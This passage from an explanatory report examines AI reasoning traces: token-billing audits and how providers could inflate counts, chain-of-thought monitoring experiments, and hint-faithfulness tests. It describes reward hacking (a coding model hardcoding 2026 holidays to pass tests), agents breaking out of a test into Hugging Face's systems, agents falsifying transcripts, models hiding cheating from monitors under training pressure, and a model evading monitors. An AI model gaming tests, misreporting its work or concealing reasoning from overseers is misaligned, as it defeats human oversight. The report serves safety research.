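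A year later, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider could beat this audit with little effort. The provider copies its real reasoning several times before it calculates the codes. Each copy is as relevant to the answer as the original, so it passes the checks. On average, this added 1,469% to the token count without detection, which would turn an honest $100 charge for reasoning into about $1,569.

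An auditor could reject identical blocks, but the provider could then vary each copy by adding a few tokens. Copying the whole trace in this way still added 687%. CoIn's basic weakness is that the provider chooses what to submit and can run the checks itself beforehand. CoIn can show that the provider committed to plausible text, but not that the model generated it while answering the question.

Hoque and colleagues found similar weaknesses in two other audits. One, from Wang and colleagues (2025), predicts the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and answer. The other, from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), is for customers who can read the text. It can flag a dishonest provider after about 70 requests.

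| What the audit checks | How a provider could get around it | Extra tokens it could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of hidden reasoning (CoIn) | Submit copies of the real reasoning | 1,469% |
| Predicted length of hidden reasoning | Rewrite the answer at greater length | 30% |
| The same prediction, with training data from the provider | Plant a trigger phrase in that data | 247% |
| Token counts for visible text | Exaggerate some counts and slightly understate the rest | 51% |

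Customers can't determine the token count from the visible text alone because the same words can be divided into tokens in different ways. "Unhappy" might be one token or two ("un" and "happy"). A provider could exploit the statistical test by claiming 10,000 extra tokens on every tenth request and 41 too few on all the others. A customer who looked at individual requests would probably notice the inflated counts, so reading the trace still offers more protection than the last row of the table suggests.

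*CoIn* and *Token Inflation* show what a dishonest provider could do. They aren't evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any other provider overcharges, since the researchers created all the false counts themselves.

For a stronger check, Hoque and colleagues suggest having a secure section of the processor count the tokens and sign a receipt, so that the provider doesn't control the count. This would work for visible text, but a provider could still pass filler through the counter and call it reasoning. To rule that out, the receipt would also have to prove that the model generated those tokens while answering the request. The researchers discuss such a receipt but don't build one.

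Receipts may be practical sooner for customers who buy through an intermediary. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a system that links each charge to a request and to a receipt from the provider. It can reveal when a bill counts one receipt twice, and it adds only 54 to 66 milliseconds per request. But it relies on the provider's signature, so it offers less protection if the provider is dishonest.

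The closest evidence about real services concerns text that customers can see. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested 15 third-party services that offer access to GPT models to find out whether any secretly made the model write longer answers. Such a service could report every token accurately and still overcharge. The researchers sent each service 20 questions, once as normal and once with wording that encourages a longer answer. The extra wording should make little difference if a service is already lengthening its answers. Seven of the 15 services showed this pattern. The test had an average false-alarm rate below 2% on models the researchers ran themselves, but they couldn't see inside the services and don't treat the result as proof of deliberate padding.

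Sun and colleagues point out that a provider could lengthen hidden reasoning in the same way, by telling the model to think in as many steps as possible. Publishing the trace wouldn't prevent this, because the model would really have generated every token, but it would at least let a customer see the repetition and ask why they were paying for it.

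## Does the reasoning reveal misconduct that the final answer hides?

Customers who pay for reasoning they can't see may also wonder whether the model did the work honestly, which the final answer doesn't always show. Suppose an online shop asks a coding model for a function that predicts delivery dates and skips public holidays in any year. The shop's 40 automatic tests all happen to use dates in 2026. The model returns code and correctly reports that all 40 tests pass. The code contains a list of holidays, which is a common way to write such a function.

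The trace reads, "Good Friday moves every year, so this needs a formula for Easter. But the tests only use 2026. List the 2026 dates and it passes." The shop will discover the error in 2027, when the function gives customers Good Friday, 26 March, as a delivery date.

A reviewer who noticed the short list could easily mistake it for an oversight. A log of the model's actions wouldn't help much, because a programmer who had misread the request would also open the tests, write the list and run the tests. A test with a 2027 date would expose the fault, but it wouldn't show that the model knew about it. Whether the model knew matters to the shop, because a model that knowingly writes code to suit the tests may do so again where nobody has thought of the right test.

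*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the people who set the task didn't intend. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, compares AI agents to "amoral students with a mostly-absent teacher".

### How much more do monitors catch with the trace?

Companies run too many agents for people to read every trace, so a second AI model, called a monitor, usually reads a record of each agent's work and estimates how likely it is that the agent misbehaved. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI introduced monitors that also read the agent's reasoning. According to the summary in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), these monitors caught reward hacking better than monitors that saw only the outcome.

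OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) followed in December with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. They measure whether a monitor can do one of the following:

- *Explain a change in behaviour.* Researchers alter the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor looks for evidence that the alteration influenced the model.
- *Identify the method.* Experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor works out which steps the model took.
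- *Predict a property of the output.* Researchers can measure the property independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions and final outputs. They also improved faster when given more time to think. One exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where the reasoning revealed very little. A monitor may therefore be good at catching a model that cheats on a test but often miss one that adopts a friend's guess.

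In another OpenAI experiment, researchers asked a model a follow-up question after it had responded, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors improved more when they could read the model's reasoning about that question than when they saw only its reply. OpenAI concluded that models are not forthcoming in their answers but reveal more in their reasoning, though it describes these results as preliminary.

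METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison with clearer numbers in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). METR gave each agent a main task, such as finding the number of votes cast in an Austrian election, and an unrelated side task to complete without attracting attention. The side tasks ranged from counting fruits in a list to installing software with a known security flaw. METR described only the main task to the monitor.

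METR set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of the runs in which the agent did only the main task, so that all monitors had the same false alarm rate. The table shows how often monitors at these thresholds caught agents that had completed a side task, averaged across monitors.

| Agent | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning | What the monitor read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 52% | 80% | Raw trace |
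| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% | Reasoning summary |

With GPT-5's raw reasoning trace, monitors missed 20% of the side tasks instead of 48%. The side tasks that the strongest monitor missed without the trace tended to be ones the agent could do almost entirely in its reasoning, which helps explain the difference. For example, an agent that counts fruits in its reasoning only has to write the total in a file, where it looks innocent among other notes.

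The smaller improvement for Claude in METR's experiment is only weak evidence that summaries are much less useful than raw traces. Monitors already caught Claude more often without its reasoning, which left less room to improve, and the two agents' results come from different sets of runs. A proper test would compare how well monitors do with the raw trace and with the summary of the same run.

The figures are also rough. METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and about six innocent runs determined each threshold. It has corrected the GPT-5 results twice, and its estimate of the trace's benefit has fallen from 53 percentage points to 28. The agents had instructions to do the side task, so they often discussed it openly in their traces. Unplanned misconduct may leave much less evidence.

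A monitor that catches 80% of misconduct can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day and 20 of them misbehave. At the rates METR reported for GPT-5, the monitor catches 16 of the 20 if it can read the reasoning trace and about 10 if it can't. Either way, it also flags about 500 well-behaved agents, so even with the trace only about one flag in 32 is correct. The company could reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more misconduct. It could also run a second check on the flags before they reach a person.

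### What happens when nobody is reading?

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with several layers. It starts with probes, which are small programs that look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes internally. An AI reviewer, an investigating agent and an automated investigation follow, and then people respond. Probes could help when the reasoning never mentions the misconduct, since Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it.

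The incident that made such systems urgent was a case of reward hacking. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goodfire, the agents were looking for ways to get away with cheating on the test.

The breach can't prove that monitoring doesn't work, because OpenAI's current monitor of reasoning wasn't running at the time. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) responds to a physicist who had cited the breach as proof. It quotes OpenAI's own report, in which the company claims that this monitor would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

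OpenAI's claim is a company's judgement about its own product, made when it already knew what the agents had done, so it doesn't prove that monitoring works either. But the reasoning was valuable afterwards. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the breach, their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The transcripts weren't fully reliable, since METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

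By September, OpenAI was monitoring agents much more widely. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories", including the reasoning, among its protections for internal development. The company also monitors every use of Astra by outside customers that involves tools, and reports that this takes significant computing power.

### Why can punishing bad thoughts hide them?

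If a monitor is used in training to lower a model's score whenever the model writes about cheating in its trace, the penalty applies to the admission, so the model can avoid it by taking the same shortcut without mentioning it.

Suppose a model earns 1 point whenever its code passes the tests. A shortcut always passes, while a proper solution is harder and passes 60% of the time. A penalty subtracts half a point. The table gives the average score for each kind of behaviour.

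| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty for admitting the shortcut | Penalty for the shortcut itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a proper solution | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it in the trace | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If developers penalize nothing, reinforcement learning teaches the model to cheat by taking a shortcut. The model scores the same whether or not it mentions the shortcut, so its reasoning can still reveal the cheating. If developers penalize the model for admitting the shortcut, it scores highest by cheating without mentioning it. The proper solution scores highest only if developers penalize the shortcut itself, which requires a way to detect shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention.

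Baker and colleagues found that, under strong training pressure, their models learned to keep cheating while hiding their intent in the reasoning. A monitor that had been useful when it only observed the models became less useful once its verdict affected their score.

Concealment isn't inevitable. In the example, a model that always mentions its shortcuts would at first do better by switching to proper solutions, since 0.6 is more than 0.5, and it might never discover that it could take shortcuts without mentioning them. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers trained models against detectors that read the models' internal activity. Some of the resulting models were honest and others concealed their cheating, depending on how good the detector was, how strong the training pressure was and how tightly the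 researchers limited changes to the model.

Developers can also make reasoning less reliable as evidence without grading it. The same review describes work in which training on outputs alone taught models to obscure their reasoning, and the models then did the same on other tasks. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026) tested models after training with rewards that conflicted with their instructions. On a task with a word limit, some models wrote up to three times the permitted length while their reasoning, which misled a monitor, mainly discussed how to stay within the limit.

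The monitor judged that those traces followed the instructions and didn't flag them. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines catching cheating with clearing innocent work, never exceeded 0.31 for any model and task. A much stronger monitor did only slightly better than a weak one, because the traces lacked the information it needed. Monitoring succeeded when a trace included a draft of the output. In this task, the output was also better evidence than the trace, since anyone could have found the problem by counting the words.

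A fall in the number of flags is hard to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, and OpenAI's other alignment tests support that. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the fall could reflect misconduct that went unnoticed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists monitoring as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

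Researchers have proposed two ways to detect misconduct that models don't normally disclose. One is to train models to disclose when they use a shortcut, which increases the share of cheating that monitors can detect. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* instead proposes cutting the trace off at different points and making the model answer immediately. If the model already gets full marks after a few lines, it probably didn't need the rest of the reasoning and may have found a shortcut. This works even if the trace never mentions a shortcut, but a model could also get full marks early because the problem is easy.

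### The accidental grading of reasoning

Most of these experiments involved deliberate training. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning while training several of the models it released. Some of its graders, the AI models that score each attempt during training, could read the reasoning as well as the output. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such mistakes and ran it on past training.

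OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of the disclosure. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale, exposing the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models remained about as monitorable throughout the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on its monitorability. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning, nearly always in more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties it measured in the traces didn't change.

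Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused. The remaining concern is about things models write very rarely. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score each time. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 15 attempts in every million. Penalties this rare would hardly show up in average scores or general tests of monitorability, but the training is so extensive that they might still teach the model to stop mentioning the desire.

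Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the mistake had suppressed warnings of this kind. Even if it had, Redwood expected the trace to reveal most harmful actions, because the model would still reason about how to carry them out. Developers would mainly lose an early sign that something was wrong with the model's goals.

The mistake may also matter less than ordinary training practices. Redwood pointed out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on bad habits in the reasoning. In December 2025, OpenAI examined two large training runs and found that reinforcement learning didn't noticeably make the models harder to monitor through their reasoning. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

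One reason is that better models can do more without writing anything down. If the shop's coding model could notice the gap in the tests and choose the shortcut without using the trace, a monitor would find no line about Easter. Reinforcement learning can also give models more control over what they write. OpenAI measured these two abilities instead of monitorability itself. It calls them imperfect stand-ins, so its prediction is less certain than a direct measurement would be.

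Developers could slow the decline by choosing different models. OpenAI found that a smaller model with more time to reason can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing and performs slightly worse, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Monitoring could become much harder if developers chose models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that such models would limit what anyone can observe.

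### Who has to be able to read the trace?

The provider's monitor can read the raw trace even if the customer never sees it. When OpenAI checks a customer's Astra agent for misconduct, the customer is safer whether the app displays the full reasoning, a summary or nothing. The public also benefits if a monitor stops an agent from attacking another company. Neither the customer nor the public needs to read the trace, as a student learning a method would, so detecting misconduct is a strong reason to generate and preserve readable traces but a weak reason to display them to everyone.

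The arrangement works less well when the customer and provider care about different things. OpenAI's monitoring is meant to catch misaligned behaviour and unauthorized actions by agents. A list of holidays that runs out in December is a serious defect for the shop, but might not count as either. If the shop can't read or monitor the trace, it has to rely on better tests and on reading the code.

Outsiders who want to check a provider's claims are in a similar position. Redwood judged OpenAI's account of the accidental grading reasonable if one trusts the company, but not convincing if one suspects it of reporting selectively. Letting Redwood see a draft helped, because OpenAI added answers to its most important questions before publication. But Redwood still depended on what OpenAI chose to share. It considered the amount of training involved the most important missing fact, and that remained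 a commercial secret.

Developers can solve part of this problem by giving researchers private access to the reasoning. OpenAI gave METR raw traces from GPT-5 for METR's experiment, on the condition that only OpenAI's own models would monitor those runs. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning. OpenAI also had a limited choice of other developers' models to compare with its own. It used three that provide their full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

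Customers who run an open-weight model have the most freedom to check its reasoning, because they can attach their own monitor and choose what it flags. A software shop, for example, could flag any trace in which the model adjusts its code to the tests. Some of these would be false alarms, since a careful programmer also thinks about the tests, but the shop could read the flagged lines and decide for itself whether the model had cheated.

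## How well does the written reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

A shop that monitors its own model can flag only what the model writes down. It will miss an influence that never appears in the trace, such as the friend's guess that determined the $96 answer to the jacket problem. Researchers have measured how often traces mention such influences, and their results range from almost never to almost always. The rate depends largely on the kind of influence and on whether the model has to write anything down to use it.

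### The hint test

The usual method is a large-scale version of the jacket experiment. In April 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers D.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that the answer is C, such as a remark that a Stanford professor chose C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to C, because the hint probably caused the change.
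4. Count how many traces in those cases mention using the hint.

If the hint changes 200 answers and 50 of the traces mention it, the score is 25%. Claude averaged 25% across several kinds of hint, and R1 averaged 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings their traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic's example is a question about which of four things increases cancer risk. The hint points to fish, and the model argues for fish at length without mentioning the hint.

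Newer models have acknowledged hints more often. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and in 69.7% of those cases the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. It varied little with model size but a lot with the kind of hint.

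| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

Part of the improvement since 2025 comes from the test itself. DeepSeek R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's version and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that R1 scored higher because the hints were more explicit and the judge counted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the provider may also have updated the model. It is therefore fairer to compare DeepSeek V3.2's 89.9% with R1's 74.8% than with the earlier 39%.

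Scores also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the trace relied on the hint. A second method first searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to other AI judges. For the professor hint, the second method gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% for the main method. Most traces evidently mentioned the professor, but many presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

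A model that usually acknowledges wrong hints may not acknowledge correct ones. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which R1's traces acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Outsiders can't run a comparable test on the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they see only summaries of the reasoning and can't tell whether the model or the summarizer left out the hint.

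Even an incomplete trace can reveal influences that someone reading only the answer would miss. In a rougher word search by Young, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 93.0% of traces mentioned it and none of the answers did. Young thinks models "systematically suppress" the information in their answers, but the prompt told them to select exactly one option, which gave them little reason to discuss anything else.

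### Is a trace unfaithful if it leaves out the hint?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test can mistake an incomplete trace for an unfaithful one. A short text can't include everything that happens inside a model. The hint may also affect the answer by changing what the model writes, even if the trace never mentions the hint. In the jacket problem, for example, the friend's guess may lead the model to write "20% of 80 is 16", and that line may then lead it to $96. The trace would be faithful about the calculation but leave out why the model chose it.

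Zaman and Srivastava found that hints a model doesn't mention can still change its answer through the written reasoning. In some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful traces counted as faithful under other tests. Larger computing budgets raised the share of hints that models mentioned, to as much as 90% in some settings. Tight budgets are a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's results, because there the traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

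A different test removes steps from the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 models. On school mathematics problems, 88% of the steps were necessary for OpenAI's o4-mini and 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Opus, at most 15% of the steps were necessary on each of six tasks, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative".

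That label is too harsh, because the test shows only that the answer didn't depend on the deleted text, not that the text was false. One of the tasks was to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, which a good model can do without writing any reasoning. If we delete the final check from the first jacket trace, the answer is still $100, but the check was correct and useful to a reader.

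### Can text help a model without meaning anything?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that a trace can make an answer more accurate even if it doesn't mean to the model what it means to a reader. Training usually rewards the final answer, whatever the trace contains. Traces sound human because the training data contains human writing, so an "aha" in a trace isn't evidence of a sudden insight. On this view, the trace works like extra prompt text that makes a correct answer more likely, even if it doesn't make sense.

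The best evidence for this comes from *Beyond Semantics* (2025), in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. They used mazes because a program can check every line of the reasoning, which it can't do for reasoning in ordinary English. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace recorded how A*, a standard search algorithm, explored that maze square by square.

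The researchers then trained other models on swapped traces. Each maze still came with its own correct path, but the search record came from a different maze. The table gives results for two kinds of maze, with each model tested on the kind it was trained on.

| Traces in the training data | Mazes without loops: solved | Valid traces among those solved | Mazes with random walls: solved | Valid traces among those solved |
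|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on swapped traces wrote out searches unrelated to the mazes they were given, but solved the mazes at least as often as the models trained on correct traces. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell, but it recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that the traces need to be consistent but don't need to be correct.

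Reinforcement learning on final answers helped the model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls solve 89.1% of them, up from 56.2%, but the share of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%, so this kind of training doesn't always make traces worse.

These experiments show that a trace can help without being relevant, but they don't show that models ignore relevant traces. The standard for validity was also very strict. A single illegal move invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens, so 97.7% validity is impressive. In a separate test, only 51.8% of solutions to the longest problems had valid traces, but a longer trace has more chances for an error.

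Language models may differ from maze models, too. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a language model first learns to predict human writing, which trains it to use words roughly as people do. Later training starts from this usage, though it can weaken it. However, Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained an existing language model, Qwen3 8B, on the mazes, so ordinary language training doesn't guarantee that a trace will be relevant.

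Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that people base their trust on checking the solution, not on how the trace sounds, which is sensible whenever a check exists. They also cite the experiment with high-school graduates as evidence that traces make people more likely to accept wrong answers, but the raw trace in that experiment barely changed the share of wrong answers people accepted. A reader who checked a swapped maze trace would quickly notice that it went through walls. A trace is more dangerous when it is sound and relevant but omits the factor that decided the answer.

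### When does a model have to write its reasoning down?

Following a hint takes almost no reasoning. A model that reads "the answer is C" can choose C without writing anything, so the hint's absence from its written reasoning may be weak evidence about harder tasks. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its questions weren't difficult enough to require written reasoning.

METR tested clues that a model couldn't use without working something out in its trace. The traces almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to tell that the model was using the clue (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). This is encouraging for detecting elaborate misconduct, which usually takes more planning than choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question.

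Models have to write long reasoning down partly because they compute each token in a fixed number of layers, or successive stages. A model with 100 layers probably can't finish 500 calculations in one pass if each needs the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this limit, called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step.

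A model may need to write down only part of its reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, give the example of a model that has to convert a patient's laboratory results into familiar units before it can make a diagnosis. It needs to write out the conversion, but it can take the patient's age into account in a single step that it never writes down.

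They measured such influences by comparing a model's answers with and without one fact about the patient:

minimum share of answers influenced = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is how often the model gives the correct diagnosis with the fact, and p₀ is how often it does without the fact. If the model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time otherwise, then sex influenced at least (50 − 40)/50 = 20% of its correct answers. At least 20% of the traces for those answers should therefore mention its influence. To be sure that the model needed a trace, the researchers also looked separately at cases in which it was right less than 1% of the time without one.

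On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either. The researchers found similar failures in four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, which are open-weight and don't represent the strongest current systems. They had to assume that a fact with a measurable effect on the answers is important enough for a trace to mention, but a doctor might reasonably use a patient's sex in a diagnosis without remarking on it.

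These results are compatible with METR's, because METR's models had to work out the clue, while the medical models could use the patient's sex directly. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the influence. If so, traces will reveal a complicated plan better than a simple bias, which limits their use to a hospital that wants to know whether its model treats men and women differently.

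### How much control do models have over their traces?

A model might also leave something out of its reasoning deliberately. To test whether models can do this, OpenAI told them how to write their reasoning, for example only in lowercase or without a certain word. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reports results for 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks.

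*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* tested whether models follow instructions about their written reasoning, such as reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 5%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. They followed instructions about their answers much better.

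Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, but longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small model's control score to less than a tenth of its earlier value. When OpenAI told models that it was monitoring them, their control rose only slightly.

These results make deliberate concealment less likely, though the tasks only approximate it. Avoiding capital letters for thousands of tokens may be harder than leaving out one motive. A model also doesn't need control over its trace to omit something by default, as many models did with the hints.

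Six months later, in September 2026, OpenAI reported less reassuring results. GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, but the evidence for this came largely from adversarial tests, in which the researchers told it to try. They found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and they think the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

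OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but the amount of misconduct that goes unnoticed may not fall when a model behaves better. Suppose an older model misbehaves in ten of every 10,000 runs and a monitor catches eight of them, missing two. If a newer model misbehaves in five and the monitor catches three, it still misses two.

### Does recurrent depth hide reasoning?

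Just before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used *recurrent depth*, and that this obscured some or all of its reasoning. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs text through the same layers more than once before producing the next token. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains the technique with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that uses its 22 layers twice. This gives it 44 layers of computation while storing parameters for only 22.

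The report alarmed several safety experts. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Others worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because if one company loops its model's layers a little, competitors may go further, until models do most of their reasoning in numbers that nobody can read.

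Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thought it very likely that Astra used looping, but noted that OpenAI hadn't officially confirmed it.

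Raschka's main point is that recurrent depth doesn't have to hide anything, because the extra passes add computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do, and the model can still write a full trace. Kahn's article is misleading here because it describes the final answer as the only readable text that a looped model produces. Astra does write traces, since OpenAI's monitors read them.

A model that computes more before each token may need to write fewer tokens, as Raschka acknowledges. At the same accuracy, Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. But larger models also need fewer tokens, without looping. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to do about as well, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. A trace can also be shorter because the model made fewer mistakes to correct.

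Raschka is probably right that looping isn't a special threat at this scale. But if larger models and looped models both write down less of their reasoning, monitors have less to read. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who was extremely concerned that Astra could apparently solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

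Greenblatt and others on Sheffield's team propose a version of opaque serial depth that would separate modest changes from drastic ones. Using all the layers of a 100-layer model twice raises the depth from about 100 to 200. Some experimental designs instead pass the model's internal numbers directly from one token to the next. Over 10,000 tokens, the longest unwritten computation in such a 100-layer model could pass through a million layers, even if the model also writes a trace.

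Sheffield and colleagues found that this depth has grown slowly in open-weight models and would probably keep growing slowly if developers only made standard models larger. They want companies to report it, partly because a company can calculate it before training a model. The depth doesn't show whether a trace is faithful, because training can make the text less informative without increasing it.

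### Which uses need a faithful trace?

A reader can check an argument on its merits regardless of its source. If a trace contains a valid proof, the theorem is true even if the model had memorized the answer and didn't use the proof to produce it. Likewise, someone who knows about diet and cancer can reject the argument for fish without knowing about the hint. Faithfulness matters when the reader wants to draw a conclusion about the model rather than the problem.

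| Use | Does it need a faithful trace? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof or calculation | No | The reader can test each step |
| Learning a method | No | The method only has to work for the student |
| Finding a fault in a prompt | Helpful, not essential | A retest can confirm or reject the diagnosis |
| Predicting mistakes on new problems | Yes | The model has to be using the method it wrote down |
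| Catching misconduct | Only partly | A suspicious line can start an investigation, but a clean trace can't rule misconduct out |
| Ruling out a hidden bias | Yes | The trace would have to mention the bias whenever it mattered |

The student who simplified 16/64 by crossing out the sixes shows the difference between the first and fourth rows. A teacher can tell that the method is wrong by reading it. But to predict that the student will also get 13/34 wrong, the teacher has to assume that the student actually used that method. Similarly, a model could write out a correct simplification but have produced the answer another way. Its trace would still teach a reader how to simplify the fraction, but it would not be a reliable basis for predicting the model's next answer.

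The last two rows differ because a warning in a trace is more informative than the absence of one. Suppose an improper factor influences 10% of a model's answers, and traces never mention it when it had no influence. If traces mention it in 70% of the cases where it did have influence, about the average in Young's test, then a trace that doesn't mention it lowers the chance that it influenced the answer from 10% to 3.2%. If they mention it in only 25% of those cases, as in Claude 3.7's results, the chance falls only to 7.7%. If they almost never mention it, as with the patient's sex, its absence from a trace provides almost no reassurance.

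Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that developers should keep using traces for communication and monitoring, but should not treat them as sufficient explanations of a model without further tests. For example, a hospital that suspects its model is biased could change only the patient's sex in many cases and count how often the diagnosis changes. This test would work even if the provider showed no reasoning.

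## Why do providers hide reasoning, and what does showing it cost?

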